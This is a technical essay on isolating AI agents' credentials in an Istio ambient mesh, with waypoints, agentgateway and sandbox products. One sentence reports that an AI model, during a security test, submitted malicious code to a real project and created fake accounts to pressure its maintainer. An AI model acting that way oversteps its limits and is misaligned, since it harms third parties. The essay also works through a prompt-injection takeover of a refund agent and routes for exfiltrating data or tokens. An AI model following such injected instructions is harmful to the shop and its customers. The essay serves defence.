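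Ztunnel's clean record in the bulletins is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because ztunnel is younger than Envoy and fewer researchers have examined it. Istio also listed the wrong-identity bug in its release notes as an ordinary fix, so someone who read only the bulletins would have missed it.

Flaws can also come from libraries. *CGA-q278-h223-7948*, an advisory from the software packager Chainguard, lists a 2026 flaw in rust-openssl against a build of ztunnel 1.26 for users who need government-approved cryptography. Rust programs use that library to call OpenSSL, which is written in C and so lacks Rust's protections. The flaw is rated as exploitable over the network, with a serious loss of confidentiality. That rating is for the library and does not show that ztunnel uses the flawed function.

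AI tools that search code for flaws could soon test this record. They can help both attackers and defenders, and a small Rust program should be among the easier programs to search thoroughly. Repairs may take longer than finding the flaws, because someone has to fix a flawed library before ztunnel's maintainers can adopt the new version. Libraries that depend on a single developer, including some that ztunnel uses, seem especially likely to fall behind on repairs.

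None of this gives a value for q, but the audit and the bulletins make a figure well under 5 percent in a given month plausible for an up-to-date ztunnel. In the days between the publication of a serious flaw and the operator's upgrade, however, q can rise to nearly 100 percent, and a hostile agent is already connected to ztunnel. An operator who runs agents beside other services therefore needs to be able to replace ztunnel across the cluster within hours, or to move the agents to separate nodes in advance.

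## What can hostile code do without seeing the key?

Hostile code in an agent's pod can do a lot of harm without breaking into ztunnel, because it only has to run where ztunnel will use the key on its behalf. Ztunnel authenticates any connection it captures from an enrolled pod, whichever program opened it and for whatever purpose. Ztunnel does guard against key theft, which would let an attacker use the key later and from other machines.

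### A takeover at five past ten

Suppose the online shop adds an AI agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. Its pod starts at 10:00 under a service account that the payment service accepts. At 10:05 the agent reads an email containing a prompt injection and follows its instructions to write and run a program. The operator notices at 10:25 and deletes the pod.

For those 20 minutes, the program can send the payment service any request the service accepts from the agent. If it issues one $50 refund a second, it gives away $60,000. Using ztunnel instead of a sidecar doesn't prevent this, because both authenticate the program's connections as the agent's. If the pod can reach the internet, the program can also relay requests from an attacker elsewhere, who can then use the agent's identity without having the key.

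The designs differ once the pod is gone:

| What the attacker can do | With a sidecar | In ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Call the payment service as the agent, 10:05 to 10:25 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the agent's key, 10:05 to 10:25 | Yes, operators should assume | No, unless the code breaks ztunnel or the node |
| Open new connections as the agent at 11:25 | Yes, from any machine that can reach the payment service | No |

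The sidecar obtained a 24-hour certificate at 10:00, so at 11:25 the stolen copy has 22 hours and 35 minutes left. Istio's security model lists an existing mesh certificate among the credentials its certificate authority accepts by default, so a thief who can reach istiod might be able to use the stolen certificate to get another before it expires. Network policies can block most machines from reaching istiod, but a pod with a sidecar needs access. Ambient mode is easier to lock down because ztunnel contacts istiod from its own pod, so application pods don't need access.

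The operator can also make the stolen certificate useless for new calls to the payment service by removing the agent's account from that service's rules. This shuts out every other agent that uses the account.

In ambient mode the attacker has nothing to connect with at 11:25, but deleting the pod may not have stopped the attack. Kubernetes normally gives a pod 30 seconds to shut down, and hostile code can keep running during that time. Kubernetes then often starts a replacement pod, and if the email is still in the inbox, the new agent may read it and run the same program. The first program may also have used its 20 minutes to do something with lasting effects, such as scheduling future refunds.

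Ambient mode helps most when pods are short-lived. If the agent's pod lasted five minutes, a key stolen from its sidecar would stay valid for nearly 24 hours after the pod ended, almost 300 times the pod's lifetime. If hostile code ran unnoticed in one pod for a month, an extra day with a stolen key would add only about 3 percent to the attacker's time.

### Traffic that avoids ztunnel

Istio's security model guarantees redirection of all TCP traffic entering an enrolled pod, but not of traffic leaving it. Istio's *Security Best Practices* describes the boundary in terms of sidecars, saying that a pod may be able to bypass its own sidecar but not another pod's. In ambient mode the proxy is out of the application's reach, but the redirection rules are still in the pod's network namespace and don't redirect most UDP traffic.

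Code that avoids ztunnel also loses the agent's identity, so the payment service can refuse it. According to Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy*, layer 4 rules are enforced by the ztunnel at the receiving end, which the agent's pod does not control. But the operator has to write the rules first. Until one applies, Istio admits every caller, and by default it also accepts plaintext. The safest approach is to deny all incoming traffic to every service and then add the exceptions each one needs. This takes work, and a forgotten exception will break something, but the operator will probably notice that sooner than a service left open by mistake.

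Destination rules can't protect a server outside the mesh, or stop the agent from sending customers' emails to one. Istio has no authorization rules for outgoing traffic. Its setting for blocking calls to undeclared services is useful for catching accidental dependencies, but Istio warns operators not to mistake it for a security policy.

The operator needs a network policy for this. Istio's *Ambient and Kubernetes NetworkPolicy* explains that the network plugin enforces such policies on the host, outside the pod. Code in the pod can't edit them there, even if its container has the network administration capability.

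Istio published an example from a team that had moved workloads from Amazon's cloud to its own hardware, where the network did not isolate services from each other. The team denied all incoming traffic by default and admitted callers by service account. It then blocked outgoing traffic except for DNS lookups and connections to port 15008, which ztunnel uses for its encrypted tunnels. Only an egress waypoint, which handles traffic to outside services, could reach the internet. When a program looks up an approved outside service, ztunnel returns a placeholder address and sends the connection through the egress waypoint. Programs can still look up other names, but the network policy drops the connections that follow.

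Under this arrangement, code that avoids ztunnel can reach only port 15008, where another mesh proxy requires a certificate that the code doesn't have. The policy must restrict the destination as well as the port, because an attacker's own server can listen on port 15008 too. The team's sample policy allows port 15008 only in Istio's own Kubernetes namespace, which appears to be a mistake because the egress waypoint runs in the application's namespace. Anyone who copies the sample should correct this. The sample also leaves DNS open, so hostile code can send out small amounts of data in the names it looks up. An operator with sensitive data should send lookups through a server that refuses unapproved names.

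Network policies take some upkeep in ambient mode. As in Cilium's integration, policies are matched against port 15008 instead of a tunnelled connection's intended port, so those that restrict incoming traffic need to allow port 15008, as well as health checks from the address Istio reserves for them. Tigera, which makes the Calico network plugin, supplies a modified ztunnel that preserves the original port, but its customers then depend on Tigera to keep it up to date.

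A new policy may also leave existing connections open until the operator restarts the proxy. Restarting ztunnel would disturb every enrolled pod on the node, so deleting the agent's pod is usually better in an emergency.

Lin (2026), in *AI Agent Gateway vs Agent Sandbox*, recommends testing such restrictions from the position of a compromised agent. Lin writes for API7, which sells a gateway for agents' traffic, but points out that a gateway can't control requests that never reach it. One suggested test is to call an outside service directly from the sandbox and confirm that the connection fails.

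### A harmful request on a permitted connection

The refund agent has to look up charges and issue refunds. If the payment service can also export every customer's records, ztunnel can't block exports while allowing lookups and refunds, because it doesn't parse HTTP. Adding an HTTP condition to ztunnel's rule would block the agent's legitimate calls too, because Istio has ztunnel treat a rule it can't evaluate as a denial.

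A waypoint can make the distinction by checking each request's method and path. The operator must then move any rule about the agent's identity to the waypoint, because connections now reach the payment pod's ztunnel under the waypoint's identity.

The waypoint's rules should list the paths the agent may use and reject all others. A waypoint and the program behind it can interpret the same path differently, and hostile code can look for those differences. With a list of forbidden paths, a mismatch can let a forbidden request through, whereas with a list of permitted paths it usually blocks a legitimate request instead. This control adds another proxy that reads payment data in plaintext, and someone has to update the rules whenever the payment service's interface changes.

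Even a waypoint with good rules can't distinguish a fraudulent refund from an honest one, because both requests use the same method and path. The payment service is better placed to detect the fraud because it has records of what the customer bought and whether the shop has already refunded it. Lin likewise warns that permission to use a tool doesn't determine which records the agent may change, or how.

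If the payment service limited the agent to 20 refunds of at most $50 each in any hour, the takeover would cost no more than $1,000. A limit this low would sometimes delay honest refunds until an employee approved them.

### Everyone who shares the agent's identity

The refund agent's pod runs the agent's main program, which employees have reviewed and which passes messages to and from the language model, alongside whatever code the model has just written. Both have the same mesh identity, so the payment service can't distinguish their requests, even if they run in separate containers within the pod.

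The operator can run the generated code in a second pod, under an account that the payment service rejects, and leave the refunds to the main program. This requires an extra pod for each agent and adds some delay. The generated code can also still influence the main program, because the model reads the code's output, which may contain another prompt injection. The main program must therefore still check each refund before sending it.

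Accounts cause a similar problem across pods, because all pods under one account share a mesh identity. If 50 refund agents work for 50 different customers under one account, mesh rules can't confine each agent to its own customer. After a takeover, the identity in the logs won't show which agent was responsible, although the pod's address might.

With one account per agent, the operator can cut off a single agent and leave the other 49 working. The payment service can also limit each agent to one customer's orders by reading the caller's identity from a header that waypoints can add.

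*When your AI agent's vendor gets compromised* (O'Rourke, 2026) tests ambient mode's identity-based rules on a small mock bank with three AI agents. O'Rourke, who works at Solo.io, simulated a compromise of one of the bank's tool suppliers and tried to use the rules to stop the theft of customer data. Such rules are most useful when a compromised tool contacts a service it has no reason to use, and much less useful when it sends the data to a service it already uses.

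If an agent starts a new pod for every task, giving each task its own account separates them most finely. At 1,000 tasks a day, the operator needs reliable automation to create 1,000 accounts, give each the right permissions and delete them afterwards. A pod's first connection may also have to wait while istiod signs a certificate for its new account. A rule that admits a whole Kubernetes namespace would avoid updating the payment service's rules for every task, but it would give every account in that namespace the same access.

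### The Kubernetes token in the pod

Ambient mode doesn't remove the service account token that Kubernetes mounts in a pod by default. Hostile code can usually read this token, copy it and use it to call the Kubernetes API with the account's permissions. Many accounts have minimal permissions, but if the agent's account can read secrets or create pods, the attacker may be able to take over other workloads.

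A copied token usually stops working sooner than a copied certificate. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, mounted tokens have limited lifetimes, and Kubernetes invalidates them when it deletes the pod. In the example, the Kubernetes API would refuse the agent's token soon after 10:25, while a key stolen from a sidecar would work until the next morning. An outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time would still accept the token until it expired. Operators can also create tokens that never expire, which should be kept out of an agent's pod.

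Hostile code would gain more if it could exchange the ordinary token for a mesh certificate, but istiod normally rejects that token because its audience is not "istio-ca". Tetrate publishes a tool that makes this exchange for legitimate programs, and the tool's sample setup mounts an additional 12-hour token with the right audience. Any program that has such a token and can reach istiod can therefore make the exchange easily.

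In some clusters, istiod may also accept a pod's ordinary mounted token. F5's *Configuring Third Party Token Projection*, an older guide, tells users of one Kubernetes installation tool to add "istio-ca" to the API server's list of audiences. Kubernetes uses that list when a token request names no audience, so ordinary mounted tokens in such a cluster probably include "istio-ca", and istiod would probably accept them. This is an inference, but *JWT first party/third party*, a 2022 forum post, includes an istiod log entry for a token with both audiences.

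Istio also has an older setting in which proxies identify themselves with the ordinary token, so any program that can read that token can request a certificate too. According to the log entry in the forum post, this setting is incompatible with the tokens that Kubernetes has mounted by default since version 1.21, so the risk is mainly in old clusters.

If the audience field of a pod's ordinary token includes "istio-ca", hostile code may be able to exchange the token for a certificate and keep using the certificate after the pod is gone. An operator can check the field by decoding the token from a test pod.

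The simplest precaution is not to mount the token, which Lin includes in a minimum design for production. As Baeldung explains, the operator does this by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false. The pod keeps its mesh identity because ztunnel uses its own token to request the certificate. The setting doesn't remove tokens mounted explicitly, so the operator has to look for those too. An agent that manages the cluster will lose access to the Kubernetes API and need another route, such as a reviewed service that accepts only a few kinds of request.

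### Permissions that reviewed code never uses

Many ordinary services have more permissions than they need, often without harm. A reviewed front end that is allowed to call every function of the payment service will still call only the two or three that its developers wrote into it. An agent is not limited to calls chosen in advance. A prompt injection or a misunderstanding of its task can lead it to read the payment service's documentation, find the export function and write a program to call it.

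An agent may also go beyond its task without an outside attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no real-world harm resulted.

An intruder who loses access to a reviewed service usually needs another flaw to get back in, which makes a stolen key valuable. But an attacker who can control an agent by email may only have to send another email. Moving the key out of the pod doesn't prevent that, so the operator has to set the agent's permissions assuming that hostile code will use all of them, as fast as the services allow, until somebody notices. If the takeover had begun at night and lasted eight hours, the refund agent could have given away $1.44 million, or $8,000 with the limit of 20 refunds an hour.

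## Can a mesh hold API keys for services outside the cluster?

The refund agent can use its mesh identity at the payment service because both are in the mesh. But agents also call model providers, code hosts such as GitHub and business software, which do not trust istiod's certificates. These services usually require an API key or another bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. If the operator puts a GitHub token in the agent's pod, hostile code can copy the token even if ztunnel protects the mesh key.

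A stolen token can also do more damage than a stolen mesh key. With Istio's defaults, a stolen certificate expires within a day and is useful only to someone who can reach the mesh, while many API keys work from anywhere on the internet until somebody revokes them. Bearer tokens are more exposed too, because every request carries the full token, usually in the HTTP Authorization header, where the server and any proxy that decrypts the request can read it. In mTLS the private key never crosses the network, so even the server can't reuse it.

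One advantage of bearer tokens is that the program writing a request doesn't need the token. Another component can add it in a header after the request leaves the program, a technique called credential injection.

Ztunnel can't inject a token because it copies bytes without parsing HTTP, so it can't find the headers. The agent also usually opens its own TLS connection to the outside service, so ztunnel receives only ciphertext, and TLS would detect any bytes it inserted. Solo.io has an alpha feature that uses ztunnel as the egress gateway, the point where traffic leaves the mesh. According to Solo.io's *Overview of egress gateways*, this feature can restrict which service accounts reach which outside addresses, but it can't apply HTTP rules or open a TLS connection on the application's behalf. It can therefore block an agent from contacting GitHub, but it can't supply the token.

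### What a component must do to add a key

Ambient mode already does part of the work:

| Task | What ambient mode provides | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Receive all traffic leaving the pod | Ztunnel captures TCP and sends traffic for declared outside services to a waypoint | A network policy that blocks other routes |
| Read the request, then encrypt it for the outside service | A waypoint can read plain HTTP and open a TLS connection | A way to handle TLS connections that the agent opens |
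| Identify the calling workload | Ztunnel proves the agent's identity to the waypoint | Separate service accounts for agents that need different keys |
| Select the secret | Nothing | A gateway that stores secrets and has rules for choosing them |
| Add the secret for approved destinations only | Rules about callers, hosts and paths | A setting that ties each secret to one destination |
| Remove the secret from anything echoed back | Nothing | A response filter, or destinations that don't echo |

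A service can return an injected key in its reply, where the agent's code can read it. agentgateway's *Static keys and passthrough* demonstrates injection by calling httpbin, a test service that returns the headers it receives, including the injected key. Ordinary services can also return keys in debugging pages or error messages. A filter that searches replies for the key will miss a compressed or encoded copy, so it is safer to send keys only to hosts and paths that don't return them.

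### A GitHub token in an ambient mesh

Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which fixes bugs in the website's code and needs a GitHub token. The operator can route its requests through agentgateway, the proxy for agent traffic that can replace Envoy in a waypoint:

1. The operator enrols the agent's Kubernetes namespace in ambient mode and creates an agentgateway waypoint in a different namespace.
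2. A ServiceEntry, Istio's record of an additional service, declares api.github.com as an outside service that accepts plain HTTP on port 80. A label on the record makes ztunnel send this traffic to the waypoint.
3. An AgentgatewayBackend gives the waypoint the real destination, port 443 on api.github.com, and turns on TLS.
4. An HTTPRoute connects the declared service to that backend.
5. A Kubernetes Secret contains the GitHub token, and the backend's authentication setting refers to it.
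6. An authorization rule admits only the coding agent's service account and only certain paths.
7. A network policy blocks the agent's other routes out of the cluster.

The agent's code then requests `http://api.github.com/repos/shop/website` without a token. The local ztunnel carries the request to the waypoint through a tunnel authenticated with the agent's identity. The waypoint checks the caller and the path, adds the token and sends the request to GitHub over a new TLS connection. The request is unencrypted between the agent and its local ztunnel, but encrypted on the network between nodes.

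The available guides cover all these steps, though not together. *AgentGateway as a direct egress forward proxy (Istio ambient)* (rvennam, 2026) tests the routing, TLS and authorization rules with the real GitHub API on Solo.io's commercial version of Istio. The permitted team's request succeeded, while another team's request and a request for a forbidden path both got error 403. The guide lists token injection only as a further option. Solo.io's *AI backends* shows how to inject a key for OpenAI's models at a waypoint, but warns that the feature is alpha and unsupported in production.

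The network policy comes from agentgateway's *Ambient Egress*. It allows DNS, Istio's components and port 15008 in the waypoint's namespace, so it avoids the apparent mistake in Istio's sample policy described earlier. The guide recommends adding provider credentials centrally at the waypoint to keep them out of agents' pods, although its demonstration adds only a harmless response header.

The guides conflict on whether agentgateway waypoints support TLS origination, in which the proxy opens the encrypted connection to the outside service. Solo.io's overview lists it as unsupported, but rvennam turned it on in the backend's settings and got a reply from GitHub. The overview may be out of date, or may refer only to Istio's own way of configuring TLS. An operator should test this with a dummy token first, because without TLS the waypoint would send the real one over the internet unencrypted.

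### Mistakes that expose the token

An operator can attach a credential to one backend, to a route or to a whole gateway. rvennam added headers for the whole gateway, which also served httpbingo.org, another site that returns request headers. This was safe because the headers contained only the caller's name and a label. If an operator attached the GitHub token there, the agent could request httpbingo.org through the waypoint and read the token in the reply. The operator should therefore attach the token only to the GitHub backend and give that backend a fixed address. Agentgateway's "dynamic" backends, which connect to whatever host the caller names, should never have a key.

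The authorization rule in rvennam's example permits any HTTP method on any path that begins with `/repos/`. In GitHub's API, a DELETE request to such a path can delete a repository if the token has that permission. A better rule would name the shop's repository and the permitted methods, and the token should have no permissions the agent doesn't need. The waypoint must also replace any Authorization header that the agent sends. Otherwise hostile code could include an attacker's token and upload the shop's files to the attacker's account through an approved host.

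Injecting a key doesn't restrict who can use it. agentgateway's *Backend authentication* warns that a route with a static key still forwards every request that reaches it. In Solo.io's OpenAI guide, the operator sets up the key and the route before the rule that limits access to one service account. Until that rule is in place, other workloads that can reach the waypoint may be able to run up charges on the shop's key, so creating the rule first would be safer.

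The same guide puts the Secret in the agent's Kubernetes namespace. Anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can mount that namespace's Secrets, so an agent with that permission could start a new pod and read the key. Keeping the waypoint and its Secrets in a separate namespace, as in agentgateway's guide, prevents this.

### The same route with Envoy

An operator can do much of this with Istio's standard Envoy waypoint. Solo.io's *L7 waypoint egress* declares the outside service in the same way, then uses a VirtualService, an Istio routing rule, to add a header to each request. A DestinationRule, which controls how the proxy connects to a service, makes the waypoint open a TLS connection.

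This method is less suitable for a real token because the routing rule contains the header's value. Anyone who can read the rule can read the token, and so can anyone with access to a Git repository where the operator keeps the configuration. The guide also adds the header before it turns on TLS. That is fine for its test value, but someone who followed the same order with a real key would briefly send the key unencrypted.

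Istio's *Migrate policies* lists the TLS settings in a DestinationRule as supported on waypoints but describes VirtualService support there as alpha. Istio strongly recommends HTTPRoute instead, which *Use Layer 7 features* lists as beta on waypoints. An HTTPRoute can also set a fixed header, but it too would contain the token in plain text.

### What agentgateway adds

Agentgateway parses more of an agent's traffic than an ordinary HTTP proxy does. Baeke (2026), in *agentgateway*, divides this traffic into calls to language models, calls to tools and messages between agents. For model calls, the gateway can identify the requested model, count the tokens (here, the units of text that providers charge for) and enforce a budget. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools, it can distinguish a request to list tools from one to run a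 tool, and permit or refuse individual tools. It could then let the coding agent read bug reports but not close them.

Agentgateway has several ways to authenticate to an outside service, and they leave different secrets exposed:

| Method | What the gateway needs | What the outside service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | The key itself, preferably in a Kubernetes Secret | The same key every time |
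| Cloud identity | Its own identity on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud | A token issued by the cloud provider |
| Signed token | A private signing key | A new signed token for each request |
| Token exchange | Access to an authorization server and a token from the caller | A narrower token based on the caller's |

Cloud identity is the best choice where the service accepts it, because no long-lived key is stored in the cluster. A signed token is also better than a static key if the service echoes its credentials back, because the agent would see only a token that expires, not the key that signed it. Token exchange suits an agent acting for a logged-in person, but the caller must send its own token, which hostile code in the pod could copy.

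Solo.io started agentgateway and gave it to the Linux Foundation. In June 2026 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a group of projects for AI agents, which announced the move in *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026). Agentgateway is developing quickly. Version 1.0 came out on 16 March 2026, according to its compatibility table, and by November Baeke was running version 1.7.0. With version 1.2, agentgateway (2026) committed to monthly releases. Its Kubernetes resources are still labelled `v1alpha1`, and Baeke warns readers to expect changes.

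Some of the changes affect security. According to agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.5, earlier versions could accept a login token that did not name its issuer or intended audience, even if the operator had specified both. Since version 1.6, the gateway rejects a streamed reply's content if the provider's content filter fails while checking it. Version 1.5 let the content through, according to agentgateway's *Release notes* for the standalone edition. An operator who puts valuable keys in this proxy needs to keep up with its releases and read the notes for each one.

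Support in Istio itself is more limited. Istio's *Use agentgateway* describes a feature, off by default, in which istiod configures the proxy only through standard Kubernetes gateway resources. The supported resources cover gateways, routes and groups of model servers, but none reads a credential from a Secret. To inject keys as described above, the operator has to run agentgateway's own controller, as in its ambient guide, or Solo.io's commercial version. Istio first supported agentgateway as a waypoint in version 1.31, released on 31 August 2026 (Istio, 2026), so few operators can have much experience with it.

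### When the agent uses HTTPS

The GitHub example works only if the agent's code requests an address that begins with `http://`. An operator can often arrange this for the agent's main program, because many model libraries have a setting for the provider's address. Solo.io's OpenAI guide uses an invented hostname, `myllm.example.com`, which exists only inside the mesh. Code that the agent writes will usually request `https://api.github.com`, the address given in GitHub's documentation. The waypoint can't add the API key to those requests because they are already encrypted when they reach it.

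Solo.io's *Agengateway waypoint egress*, a product guide for agents that keep their own keys, includes a sample rule that allows only POST requests to OpenAI. But its test command opens an HTTPS connection, and the guide has no step that decrypts it, so the waypoint shouldn't be able to read the request method. The test also sends a GET request, which the rule should refuse even if the waypoint could read the method.

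A gateway can handle HTTPS in two ways. It can leave the connection encrypted and check only the hostname, which a client normally sends unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. This limits where the agent can connect, but the gateway can't add a key to the encrypted request. With TLS interception, the gateway presents its own certificate for api.github.com, decrypts the request, adds the key and opens a second TLS connection to the real server. This works only if the agent's programs trust the certificate authority that signed the gateway's certificate.

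agentgateway's *Egress proxy* gives configurations for both methods in the standalone edition. To intercept every site, the gateway needs the authority's private key so that it can create a certificate for each hostname the agent requests. Anyone who stole that key could impersonate any website to any program that trusts the authority. The operator should therefore install the authority only in the agents' pods, never on employees' computers.

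Interception has other drawbacks. Programs that come with their own list of trusted certificate authorities, or accept only one particular certificate, will stop working until someone reconfigures them. The agent can no longer check GitHub's real certificate and depends on the gateway to do so. The gateway can also read everything the agent sends, including passwords for sites where the gateway has no key to add. The guide's configuration for intercepting all traffic has no list of permitted destinations, so the operator has to add one.

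It is better to intercept only connections to the few hosts that need keys and pass other approved connections through without decrypting them. In agentgateway's configuration for this, the gateway has certificates issued in advance for the chosen hostnames, so it doesn't need the certificate authority's private key. An intruder in the gateway could then impersonate only those sites.

Agentgateway also has no proxy mode that can both decrypt TLS and authenticate clients. An operator who adds a GitHub token in the mode that decrypts TLS can't use the other mode's password check, and therefore needs another way to control who reaches the proxy, such as a separate proxy for each agent and a network policy that admits only that agent's pod.

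Programs also have to be configured to use this proxy, usually through an environment variable. Hostile code can ignore the variable, so the network policy has to block its direct connections. For programs that don't follow the proxy setting, rvennam recommends a dedicated intercepting proxy from another vendor instead of agentgateway.

### Where the secret ends up

A waypoint can keep an API key further from an intruder in the agent's pod than a node proxy can. The node proxy, ztunnel, has to run on the agent's node, but a waypoint can run on another machine. If the operator keeps the waypoint off the agents' nodes, an intruder who escaped from the pod to the node would not get the GitHub token. The intruder would still get the agent's mesh key and could use it to call GitHub through the waypoint.

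As with the mesh key, hostile code could use the token until the operator deleted the pod, but it could not steal a copy unless GitHub or the waypoint included the token in a reply.

The mesh identity also replaces the key that an agent uses to identify itself to an ordinary gateway, such as the one in Baeke's setup. Hostile code can copy that key and use it from any machine that can reach the gateway. In ambient mode, ztunnel proves the agent's identity, so the pod needs no gateway key. Shared service accounts remain a weakness, as Solo.io's *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30* points out. If two customers' agents share an account, the waypoint may give one customer's agent the other customer's token.

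Injecting credentials makes the waypoint a much better target, because an intruder who breaks into it gets every API key in its memory as well as the traffic. The agent can also attack the waypoint directly, since the waypoint has to parse the HTTP requests and tool calls the agent writes. Agentgateway is written in Rust, as ztunnel is, which helps prevent memory bugs, but a mistake in the rules that match callers to keys could still expose the keys.

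Suppose one waypoint holds the API keys for 50 customers' agents, with three keys per customer, and one of the agents is hostile. If the keys were in the agents' pods, the hostile agent would get its own customer's three keys. With the shared waypoint, it gets none unless it compromises the waypoint, in which case it gets all 150. If the chance of a compromise is 2 percent, the expected loss is three keys in both designs, but with the shared waypoint nearly all the stolen keys would belong to other customers. A separate waypoint for each customer would limit the loss from a compromise to three keys, but the operator would have to run 50 waypoints.

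Even with separate waypoints, one agentgateway controller can configure all of them, and it has to get the credentials from Kubernetes Secrets. Since version 1.5, an operator can limit the controller's write permissions to specific namespaces, but the controller keeps its cluster-wide read permissions. An intruder who took over the controller could therefore probably read every customer's keys.

Envoy AI Gateway lets a trusted filter supply the credential for each request, so the gateway's configuration doesn't need to contain one static key for everyone. The filter could fetch a customer's key from a separate store only when that customer's agent makes a call. An intruder who spent a day in the gateway could still collect the keys that passed through it. But if the store required more than the gateway's request to release a key, the intruder couldn't get the keys of customers whose agents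 made no calls that day.

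## Where do agent sandboxes keep their credentials?

An operator has to combine a waypoint, several routing rules and a network policy to inject API keys in an ambient mesh. Many operators instead use a ready-made sandbox, an isolated container or small virtual machine that runs the agent's code. Several sandbox products can now add API keys to an agent's requests.

The component that holds the credentials can run inside the sandbox, in a container beside it, elsewhere on the same machine, or on a remote gateway. Its location determines what hostile code must break through to reach the token, and whose other tokens that code would find there. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, so it shows what they built but not how well those products resist attack.

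### Sandbox0's node daemon

Sandbox0 is an open-source platform that runs agent sandboxes on Kubernetes. Its node daemon, netd, is the closest match to ztunnel, because a single netd serves every sandbox on a node. Sandbox0's *API Key Security for AI Agents* explains how netd adds a credential. For the online shop's coding agent, the steps would be:

1. The agent's code makes an ordinary request to `https://api.github.com`, with no token.
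2. Rules on the node redirect the connection to netd. They use TPROXY, a Linux feature that hands a connection to a local proxy without changing its addresses.
3. Netd compares the destination with the credential rules for that sandbox.
4. If a rule matches, netd fetches the GitHub token and adds it in an Authorization header.
5. Netd sends the request to GitHub over a new TLS connection.

With netd, the sandbox doesn't hold even a placeholder credential. In the more common method, which Sandbox0 calls a phantom token, the agent gets a random string that looks like an API key. Its software sends requests to a proxy on localhost, which replaces the string with the real key. This works only for programs that use the proxy, whereas netd captures the connection even if the program isn't set up to use one.

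A stolen placeholder key should be useless without the proxy, though Sandbox0 also counts having no fake key to steal as an advantage. Placeholders can help with programs that won't start without a key. Sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists older programs that must read a fixed key from a file or an environment variable among the cases netd doesn't support.

Like agentgateway, netd has to intercept TLS to add a header to an HTTPS request, and both fail with the same kinds of programs.

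If netd can't get the token, it blocks the request by default, but the operator can set it to send the request without one. Sandbox0's guides don't cover a crash of netd itself, so an operator should stop netd on a test node and check that the sandboxes there lose their outside connections.

Sandbox0 controls where a sandbox can connect through traffic rules, which are separate from its credential rules and allow everything by default. Hostile code in a default sandbox couldn't copy the GitHub token, but it could upload the shop's source code to any server. The operator should switch the sandbox to `block-all` mode and allow only the destinations the agent needs.

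### What netd's memory contains

Unlike ztunnel, netd has to parse HTTP to add a token, so it takes on a risk that ztunnel's designers avoided. It also handles gRPC, the messaging protocol MQTT, the proxy protocol SOCKS5 and the Redis database's protocol, each with its own login method. For Redis, netd sends a login command before the agent's first command. Sandbox0 (2026) has also added SSH, so an agent can push code to GitHub without having the private key.

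Netd's secrets are also more varied than ztunnel's. According to Sandbox0's *Credential*, an operator can store tokens, passwords, and client certificates with their private keys.

| | Ztunnel | Netd |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in memory | Private keys for mesh certificates | API tokens, passwords and private keys for client certificates |
| How long a stolen copy works | Up to 24 hours by default | Often until the outside service revokes it |
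| Plaintext it handles | Whatever the application sends unencrypted | That, and the HTTPS requests it decrypts |
| Application protocols it parses | None | HTTP, gRPC, SOCKS5, MQTT, Redis and SSH |
| Whom a thief could impersonate | The node's workloads, to services in the mesh | The sandboxes' owners, to outside services |

An intruder may also be able to impersonate websites to the sandboxes. Sandbox0 uses one interception authority per cluster, and the operator can supply its key in a Kubernetes Secret. Each netd probably needs a copy of that key to create certificates for the hostnames its sandboxes request. If so, an intruder who took over one node could forge certificates that sandboxes on all other nodes would trust, but would still have to divert those sandboxes' traffic.

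Netd gets its secrets from egress-broker, a service in the cluster that plays a similar role to istiod. Sandbox0's guides don't mention a check in the broker equivalent to istiod's node check. Without one, an attacker who stole a netd credential might be able to collect secrets for sandboxes across the cluster, so anyone who hosts Sandbox0 should test whether the broker has such a check.

Old secrets can also build up in the cache. According to Sandbox0's article, netd keeps the secrets it has fetched in memory, by default until it restarts. Suppose a node runs 20 sandboxes at a time, each for an hour and each for a different customer. After a week, netd could have cached secrets for 3,360 customers, unless it also deletes them when a sandbox ends. If the operator limited the cache to five minutes, the number would be about 22. The limit also matters when an operator replaces a key, because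 netd may go on using the cached copy of the old one. (The network guide describes the cache limit as a setting of the broker, so secrets may build up there instead.)

Like ztunnel, netd must work out which sandbox opened each connection. The guides don't explain how, but TPROXY preserves the source address, so netd may well use that address. Sandbox0 keeps idle pods ready and assigns them to customers on request, and a paused sandbox can resume in a new pod. The record of which address belongs to which sandbox therefore changes often. If netd used an outdated record, it could add one customer's token to another customer's request.

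### Outside the virtual machine

Cloudflare and Vercel put the credential holder on the same machine as the sandbox but outside the sandbox's virtual machine.

On Cloudflare, the customer writes an outbound Worker, a short JavaScript program that receives the sandbox's outgoing HTTP requests and can change, log or refuse them. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example Worker that looks up a token by the sandbox's container ID and adds the token to the request. The platform supplies the ID, so the sandbox doesn't need a credential to identify itself to the Worker.

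Cloudflare creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and installs the authority's certificate in that sandbox. The private key stays in what Cloudflare calls a "sidecar process", which serves only that sandbox and appears to run outside it. This process decrypts the sandbox's TLS traffic and passes the request to the Worker, which has access to the API token. Someone who stole one authority's key could impersonate websites to only one sandbox, whereas with Sandbox0 a stolen key might work across a whole cluster.

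Customers can change a sandbox's outbound traffic rules while it is running. For example, a coding agent could reach GitHub and the npm package registry during setup, then lose web access before it runs any generated code. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, when the customer replaces a secret in the Worker's environment, the next request uses the new one.

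The customer's code partly determines what happens on failure. Cloudflare's example doesn't check whether the lookup found a token, so a request could still go out without one. A careful customer would have the Worker return an error instead.

On a developer's own computer, Cloudflare instead starts a helper inside the container's network namespace and adds redirection rules, much as ambient mode does in a pod. A local test therefore doesn't fully check the barrier Cloudflare uses in production.

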